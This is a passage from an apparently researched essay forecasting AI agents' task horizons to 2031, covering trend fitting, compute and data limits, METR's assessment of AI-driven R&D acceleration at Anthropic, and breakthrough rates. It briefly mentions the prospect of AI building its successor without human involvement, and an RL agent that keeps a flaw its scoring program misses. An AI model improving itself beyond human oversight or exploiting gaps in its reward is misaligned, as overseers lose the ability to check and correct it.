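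The 50% horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 with the linear trend, and between July 2028 and March 2032 with the quadratic trend. With the saturating trend, it almost never reaches even one month. The projection therefore depends more on the shape the forecaster believed in before seeing the data than on the data.

The reanalysis also confirms that errors in the starting level matter less. It calculates the 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length, and then for a task picked at random from all those of that length. The second horizon is about a tenth as long, because some tasks are very hard. But if the quadratic and power-law trends are given equal weight, the average date for reaching a 125-year horizon moves by only ten months, from June 2030 to April 2031.

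The horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came too late to be included in this analysis. They make a ceiling of a few hours very unlikely, but they don't rule out a ceiling of a few hundred hours, and one that low would still change the five-year forecast.

### How far wrong a real trend can lead

Even if a forecaster knew that growth would be exponential on average, her five-year projection could be far off. Progress varies from year to year, and she has to estimate the average rate from a short record.

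Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how large such errors are for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing. For each year in the data, they used only the preceding few years to project the cost up to 20 years ahead, then compared these projections with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year sets the technology back for good unless a lucky year follows. If the forecaster has m years of data and looks T years ahead, the variance of her error is

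K²(T + T²/m)

The K²T term in the variance comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The K²T²/m term comes from the error in the estimated yearly rate, which recurs in every year of the projection. METR's original series covers about six years, so for a five-year projection (m = 6, T = 5) the variance is K²(5 + 25/6) = 9.17K², and the standard error is about 3.0K.

This assumes she knows K. If she has to estimate it from the same six years, the variance grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3, and the standard error is 3.9K. Farmer and Lafond also found that the simple formula gave squared errors about half as large as the real ones. They got a good match by assuming that years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another. With their best-fitting value for this tendency, the standard error is about 5K, although they warn that this version of the formula is inaccurate for short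 records.

K for time horizons is uncertain, but it is probably not small. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also varied more. The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell the fastest, dropped by 57% in a typical year, with a K equivalent to 1.2 doublings. If K is one doubling a year for time horizons, the projection of three working years has these ranges, from one standard error below to one above:

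| What the forecaster assumes | Standard error | Range after five years |
|---|---|---|
| K is known | 3.0 doublings | 4 working months to 25 working years |
| K is estimated from six years | 3.9 doublings | 2 working months to 46 working years |
| K is estimated, and fast years follow fast years | About 5 doublings | 1 working month to 100 working years |

About a third of outcomes would fall outside even these ranges. METR's original 80% interval for when models would reach a one-month horizon was only about two years wide, because it allowed for errors in the data but not for changes in the trend. METR said most of its uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether its tasks resemble real work.

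Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested, which favours METR's long-run doubling time of seven months over its recent one. But if the rate changed in 2024, the older data is misleading and the forecaster has only about two useful years. The standard error is then 4.2K even if she knows K.

The formula has no ceiling and no lasting acceleration, so it can't help choose between the three kinds of growth. It also doesn't model sudden changes of trend. Several occurred in the data, and Farmer and Lafond found them too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. But they had excluded 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, because the record showed no clear improvement. Their results therefore describe technologies that improved over the period, and a forecaster in 2026 can't know whether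 AI will be one of them in 2031.

A dollar per watt also means much the same thing from year to year, apart from inflation, whereas the meaning of an hour of task length depends on which tasks METR includes and which people it times. The formula treats every past value as exact.

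## What drives improvement and what could slow it

A forecaster can't tell from past horizons which curve growth will follow, but the causes of that growth offer further evidence. Developers have trained each generation of models with more computing power and data, found more efficient methods, and begun to use AI in their own research. Horizons can keep doubling until 2031 only if enough of these causes last or new ones replace them.

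### Computing power and its cost

In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grows four- to fivefold a year for leading models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) cite this estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and also find that OpenAI's research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025.

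Five more years of fourfold annual growth would make the largest training run about 1,000 times as large. The cost would grow less because chips improve. If, for example, a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, a developer that spends $1 billion on a run today would need about $190 billion for the larger run in 2031.

Revenue has grown fast enough to make such plans conceivable. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Even at the 2024 rate, $50 billion of revenue would become about $17 trillion in five years, more than half the annual output of the US economy, so revenue growth will almost certainly slow well before then. When it does, either investors will have to cover more of the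 cost of compute, or compute will grow more slowly too.

Electricity could also become a limit. Suppose a developer trains its largest model in a data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Even with chips ten times as efficient, a thousandfold increase in compute would require 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. Developers can spread training over many sites, but they still need power stations, transmission lines and chip factories, which take years to build. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that increasing lead times will slow the growth of compute.

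OpenAI's spending forecasts, reported by The Information in September 2025, imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. The company made these forecasts before the revenue growth of 2026, so the slowdown may come later.

### Data

Pre-training also needs text. A common rule of thumb is that the most efficient amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a developer that uses four times the compute needs twice the text. JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting* cites Epoch AI's estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good public text exist and that developers will run out between 2026 and 2032. A developer that trains on 30 trillion tokens today and doubles the amount every year would reach that limit in a little over three years.

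Running out of public text wouldn't end progress, because reinforcement learning depends on problems that a program can score. Such problems are scarce in physical engineering. At the price Han and colleagues paid engineers to write them, 100,000 would cost about $470 million. A large developer could afford that but might struggle to find enough engineers.

### A model that ties horizons to compute

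Slower compute growth would hurt in two ways, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues combine both effects. In their model, the 50% horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = k(AC)^γ

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the training compute. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute available for experiments:

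dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles at the level where A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If C and E both grow at a rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

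Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of horizons. These rates are logarithmic, so doubling each year is half as fast as quadrupling each year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, horizons double every 6.8 months if compute grows fourfold each year, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months. If compute only doubled each year, horizons would double every 13.6 months.

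The estimate of γ comes from two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms, so compute should explain most of the differences in their horizons. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute along lines of similar slope in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. If returns to compute diminish like this, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

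The same method puts algorithmic improvement at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. That interval is too wide to show whether algorithmic progress is slowing because good ideas are getting harder to find.

### Why the delay is longer at 80%

Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, the model predicts that the 50% horizon will reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. It predicts a delay of seven years for the 80% horizon. That delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows.

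Suppose horizons grow at the old rate until the start of 2028 and at a quarter of that rate afterwards. A milestone that the old trend would reach 16 months after the slowdown begins would instead take 64 months, a delay of four years. One that the old trend would reach in 28 months would take 112, a delay of seven years. At the old rate, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon. The slowdown stretches that year to four, which accounts for the three additional years of delay.

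Horizons have since risen above the paper's trend. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours. Even if horizons then returned to doubling every seven months, the 50% horizon would reach one month around spring 2028, or later that year with the slowdown in the example. The 80% horizon would reach one month in mid-2029 without the slowdown and in 2034 with it. So slower compute growth could still prevent agents from becoming reliable on month-long tasks by the end of 2031.

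All of this depends on the assumption that experimental compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more hardware.

An appendix adds labour to the model, with about twice the weight of experimental compute. This hardly changes the result, because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year. With labour included, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI multiplies the work each researcher can do, the effective workforce could grow much faster than the number of staff. By the appendix's formula, it would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to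 twofold a year.

### Was the fast pace a one-time gain?

The compute model also does not easily explain why horizons began in 2024 to double about every three to four months, since compute growth did not speed up to match. One explanation is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, a shift they can make only once.

When OpenAI released o1, reinforcement learning used a small part of developers' compute, so they could expand it much faster than the total. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second, its compute grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second. After that, its share can at most double, so its compute soon grows no faster than the total.

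If this explanation is right, then in 2026 or 2027 horizons should go back to doubling every seven months. Models would still be two years ahead of the old trend, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months would.

The slowdown had not appeared by autumn 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. It estimates that the 50% horizon doubled 2.86 times, from 12 hours to 87, based on the rise in a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR's tasks are too short to confirm this, but its estimate of the 80% horizon also rose about sevenfold in roughly half a year, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview.

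A single jump doesn't establish a trend, and according to the blog thezvi, someone who looks only at publicly released models can still argue that progress stepped up once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. The argument for a one-time gain also allows for a slowdown as late as 2027, so the 2026 results weaken it but don't refute it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a further acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

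METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company made about as much progress as in the previous two. The earlier period already included much of the rapid progress that followed o1. If that progress had been a one-time gain that was running out, the rate should have fallen.

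The calculation includes several models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 without the newest of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

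METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. For now, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, although researchers told METR of signs that this could change soon.

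METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the study. Twelve months is only about a fifth of the time to the end of 2031, and the strongest arguments about electricity and revenue concern the later years.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

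The 80% estimate is harder to support than the acceleration. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its employees do. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job is only 1.85 times as fast.

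People also misjudge their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the trial is evidence about self-reports, not about AI's current effect. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, among other problems.

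Code output can be measured without relying on staff's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI may write longer code for the same job, or code for less important jobs. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

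METR saw better evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the two conclusions that matter most for a five-year forecast, AI's share of the acceleration and the absence of bottlenecks.

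METR is at least a more independent source than Anthropic's own public reports. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one indicator.

### Catching up, and other objections

The estimate also depends on METR's method. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

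Some of Anthropic's acceleration may be catching up, if it started from an unusually low rate. If it begins a year five points behind its rivals on the index and ends level with them, it gains five points more than they do, even if frontier research is no faster than before. Anthropic could do this by adopting methods that others had already shown to work, and the extra gain would end once it had caught up. METR lists a low rate in 2023 to 2025 as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. The five-year forecast doesn't depend on which company succeeds, so 1.4 may be the more useful figure for it.

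Other inputs also grew, and they could have contributed to the acceleration even if training compute didn't grow faster. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue grows about tenfold a year, and the company could spend that money on staff, experiments and training data. METR had data on several of these inputs and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but readers can't check how it separated their effects from AI's.

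The index also doesn't measure progress on every kind of work. As Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less. A model could improve twice as fast on coding problems but no faster at noticing that a site survey omits a gas main. Describing progress as "1.9 times as fast" also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level, which is as hard to establish for the index as for time horizons.

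The estimate may also be too low. METR notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact, and that AI may take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gives at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Import AI 455*, 2026). *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes some observers who expect a rapid acceleration and others who see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

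Their disagreement stems from the assumption in the compute model. If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, AI that writes code faster will soon leave them waiting for the same chips. If AI can choose better experiments and get more out of each one, progress can speed up on the same hardware. Anthropic's results for the past year favour the second view, but they don't show how long such gains can continue if compute growth slows in 2028.

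### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also slow progress by pausing training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

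On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. By early November, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. The proposed slowdown is voluntary, and a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out that Amodei made his appeal while METR was working at Anthropic. METR estimated that in October, the month after the appeal, Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate.

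Short pauses make little difference to a five-year forecast. A two-week pause delays later milestones by about two weeks, or less if other research continues. A lasting agreement could matter far more. If it lengthened the doubling time from seven months to 14 for five years, horizons would grow about 20-fold instead of 380-fold. A 16-hour horizon would then reach about two working months instead of three working years.

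## Unforeseen breakthroughs

Progress could also depart from its trend if somebody discovers a method that no forecaster has allowed for. Such a breakthrough could make models improve faster or let them solve problems they couldn't solve before. The clearest recent case is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Forecasters can't describe the next breakthrough in advance, but they can estimate roughly how often breakthroughs happen.

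### Predicting a discovery and making it

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that we can't predict how knowledge will grow. The second premise rests on the idea that someone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. For example, *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* points out that a physicist who wanted to predict general relativity in 1901 would have needed Einstein's equations.

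A related argument is that forecasters may think of a breakthrough but lack evidence that it will work. In 2022, an AI researcher could have described the idea of rewarding a model for correct answers until it learned to reason at length. But she would have had little reason to believe that it would work so well until somebody tried it, and by then it would no longer have been a prediction. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023) discusses both arguments and replies that we can know useful things about future science without knowing its results. For instance, engineers can judge whether an experiment is good enough to find out if fusion power will ever be commercially useful, even though they don't know the answer yet.

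Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects more directly that if "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody knows it now. This doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge, or that it will upset a particular forecast. Some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. Popper himself accepted that people can make limited predictions about society under stated conditions.

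Popper's argument therefore rules out much less than it seems to. A forecaster can predict that agents will design footbridges reliably by 2031 without saying how, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a bigger problem for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. METR's line is a trend, and it may depend on researchers continuing to find new methods.

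### What changed in September 2024

Researchers already had most of the techniques needed to build a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and in 2022 a team at Google showed that models solve more arithmetic and logic problems when the examples in their prompts show the intermediate steps. The same year, another team had a model write out solutions and then trained it on the ones that reached the right answer.

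OpenAI's o1 combined these ideas at a much larger scale. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The company reported that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more computing time on each problem. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

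OpenAI didn't publish its method, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a similar one in January 2025. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage A:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The developer adjusts the model to make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, then repeats this over many problems. DeepSeek found that the model's reasoning grew longer during training although nobody had told it to write more.

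If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. This may help explain why the method became popular only in 2024, when models had become good enough, even though its components were older.

### How much progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress before and after this change on four measures: METR's 50% horizon, Epoch's capability index, a combined mathematics score, and a score from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

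The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. For horizons, the lines are straight on a logarithmic scale. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study can't establish the exact rate. It also can't isolate the cause, because developers began to use written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

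WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can easily check the answer. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks. Nobody can tell whether it sped up in physical engineering, because benchmarks such as PLE and EngiWorld appeared only in 2026 and have no scores from before the speedup.

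A simple projection shows how much the change mattered in software. A forecaster in August 2024 who started from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and assumed one doubling every seven months would have expected a horizon of about 2 hours in February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, which was nearly six times as long and about a year and a half ahead of the projection. The forecaster would have correctly predicted growth but underestimated it by enough to matter a great deal to anyone planning to use the agents.

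### A rate of arrival

The simplest way to include breakthroughs in a forecast is to assume that they arrive independently at an average rate of r a year. The chance that none arrives in T years is then e^(−rT), so the chance of at least one in five years is

P = 1 − e^(−5r)

If breakthroughs arrive at a rate of r = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, the chance of at least one within five years is 63%. If only one in four is relevant to the problem, the rate of relevant breakthroughs is 0.05 a year, and the chance of at least one in the same period falls to 22%. For example, a new way to train on tests might help an agent move a database but not help one read a site survey.

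The rate of 0.2 breakthroughs a year is illustrative, but a plausible count supports it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) traces most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to two changes. In 2017, researchers introduced the transformer, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In 2022, they found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Adding reasoning models gives three breakthroughs in the 14 years since 2012, or about 0.2 a year.

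Counting differently changes the answer a great deal. All the rates in this table are illustrative:

| What counts as a breakthrough | Rate per year | At least one in five years | At least one that bears on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a change as large as the transformer | 0.1 | 39% | 12% |
| Also a better training recipe or reasoning models | 0.2 | 63% | 22% |
| Any new method that most developers adopt | 1 | 99% | 71% |

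The last column assumes one in four in every row, which is probably too high for the bottom row. Two forecasters who disagree about whether there will probably be a breakthrough may therefore differ only in what they mean by "breakthrough".

Three events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If breakthroughs arrive at random, three in 14 years is compatible with a true rate of 0.04 to 0.63 a year (a 95% interval), so the chance of at least one in five years could be 20% to 96%. The estimate also depends on the starting year. If the count begins in 2017, just in time to include the transformer, the rate is one every three years and the chance is 81%. The rate may also change, for instance if AI speeds up AI research.

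A breakthrough in November 2031 would come too late for the footbridge, because developers need time to turn a discovery into a product and engineers need time to test it. If that takes 18 months, only discoveries in the first three and a half years count. At r = 0.2, the chance of at least one breakthrough then falls from 63% to 50%, and the chance of a relevant one falls from 22% to 16%.

### How much a breakthrough would change the forecast

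The calculation so far gives the chance that a breakthrough arrives. The chance that agents become reliable also depends on how likely they are to get there with and without one:

P(success) = P(breakthrough) × P(success with it) + P(no breakthrough) × P(success without it)

People disagree mostly about the last of these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, distinguishes two camps among forecasters of general AI. "Scaling maximalists" expect more compute and AI-assisted research to be enough, with new algorithms playing a minor role. "Paradigm shift advocates" think today's methods have to change first, though they disagree about how much.

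Suppose someone in the first camp gives agents a 70% chance of becoming reliable without a relevant breakthrough and 80% with one, while someone in the second camp gives 5% and 50%. With a 22% chance of a relevant breakthrough, their overall forecasts are 72% and 15%. If breakthroughs come twice as often, the forecasts rise to 74% and 23%. So the rate of breakthroughs mainly affects the forecasts of people who think current methods won't suffice, and better evidence about that rate would leave most of the disagreement between the camps unresolved.

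### Are past breakthroughs already in the trend?

One objection is that this calculation counts breakthroughs twice. METR's trend line covers the years when reasoning models arrived, so its slope already includes their effect. Extending the line assumes similar gains will continue, so adding more for the next breakthrough would count those gains again.

The objection is correct about the bonus, but it also means that the line will continue only if breakthroughs keep coming at about the old rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one breakthrough arrives every five years on average and makes horizons ten times as long, and that the long-run doubling time of seven months includes this effect. In a typical five-year period, horizons grow 380-fold, of which 38-fold comes from everything else. From a 16-hour horizon, the possibilities for the next five years are:

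| Breakthroughs | Probability | Growth | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 38-fold | 4 working months |
| One | 37% | 380-fold | 3 working years |
| Two | 18% | 3,800-fold | 30 working years |
| Three or more | 8% | At least 38,000-fold | At least 300 working years |

Allowing for breakthroughs in this way hardly moves the central forecast, but it widens the range around the trend, making much shorter and much longer horizons more likely than the trend line alone suggests. The S-curve model of Ge and colleagues is an extreme version of this approach, since its growth stops unless a new source of improvement arrives.

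Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence that a smooth trend can depend on very few discoveries. They tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together with the move from the LSTM, the improvements saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

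The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The advantage was 29-fold at the better of two performance levels they compared directly, and about 77-fold when extrapolated to 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they estimated a 352-fold gain from moving to an early transformer. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain the researchers could reconstruct.

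So one discovery can look like years of steady progress, because its benefit grows as developers use more compute. This weakens the reply to the double-counting objection in one respect. A trend can stay smooth long after a breakthrough without another one, provided that compute keeps growing. But a forecaster can't count the resulting growth in efficiency as a separate source of future progress. The efficiency of a modern transformer design relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as compute increases, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. Developers already use transformers, so the 63% gives them nothing beyond what their extra compute provides.

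The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated to training runs many thousands of times as large. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain. The study ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reasoning models. It cites a separate estimate that these models brought a tenfold gain in compute.

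### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record that normally rises by 2 units a year suddenly rises by 200, the jump is 100 years. The investigation found ten events that clearly produced a jump of at least a century, including the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic.

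Jumps of this size were rare. The average trend had 0.001 of them a year, or a 0.5% chance of one in five years. They accounted for 14% of all progress. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency for technology in general is probably lower. But nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, and an average over centuries of slow change may understate the modern rate.

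Reasoning models put software horizons perhaps a year and a half ahead of the old trend, far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a "moderate" jump. AI Impacts also found no ten-year jump in computer chess, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a famous competition in 2012, although the earlier image-recognition record covered only two years. The study is therefore good evidence against expecting a century of progress overnight, but it offers little evidence about smaller breakthroughs. When horizons double every seven months, even an 18-month lead makes them about six times as long as the trend would predict.

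Some jumps were also easier to foresee than Popper's argument suggests. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes improved gradually for years without affecting the record time for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When they first could, in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best ships. Someone who followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump without inventing anything. Forecasters can look for similar thresholds in AI. If reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, then agents that go from never succeeding at a class of design tasks to succeeding once in twenty attempts might soon improve much faster, provided somebody has built an automatic checker for those tasks.

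### When a method stops paying

A promising method can also disappoint. The Egyptians raised the height of the tallest structure from 62.5 to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The largest ships of the Royal Navy grew faster and faster until the 1860s, along a curve that would have reached infinite size late in that decade. The SS Great Eastern, a civilian ship about five times as heavy as any before it, came more than a decade early even by that curve. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. Its history is a reason for caution when extending a hyperbolic curve through METR's horizons. Grace also describes the opposite case. After the discovery of a new family of superconductors in 1986, the record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance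 jumped and then kept rising at 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4.

A forecast can include setbacks in the same way as breakthroughs. If setbacks large enough to change the trend occur at an illustrative rate of 0.15 a year, the chance of at least one in five years is 53%. If breakthroughs occur independently at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of having neither in that period is 17%. A forecast that extends the current trend can still be right if the breakthroughs and setbacks cancel out.

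Some flaws also persist or get worse with more training. An influential rule from 2020 was to spend most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. The rule was based on small experiments and worked well near their scale, but it became more wasteful as models grew, until it was corrected in 2022. It is unclear how many developers followed it.

Reinforcement learning can preserve a flaw if the scoring program doesn't detect it. If developers train an agent on thousands of footbridges but the program omits the combined sideways and twisting vibration that the Eurocodes did not fully address, a bridge that sways this way gets the same reward as one that doesn't. More training gives the agent no reason to avoid the problem until somebody notices it and changes the scoring. A new method can sometimes remove a flaw that larger models keep, as when Qwen3 models trained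 to reason stopped repeating the errors in their own records. But if the swaying spoils one design in ten and nobody fixes it by 2031, an agent that does everything else perfectly would have about a 6% chance of passing the strict footbridge test.

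## From general progress to a particular problem

Average progress is fairly predictable, but progress on any one task is much less so, and agents can be years further ahead in one kind of work than in another. Even a forecaster who knew how much models would improve by the end of 2031, including the effect of every breakthrough and setback, wouldn't know whether agents would design footbridges reliably.

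### Smooth errors and sudden successes

Developers can predict a new model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, before they train it. The loss is the average of −ln P over all the tokens in a text, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or 14%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss L falls smoothly as training compute C grows:

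L ∝ C^(−0.05)

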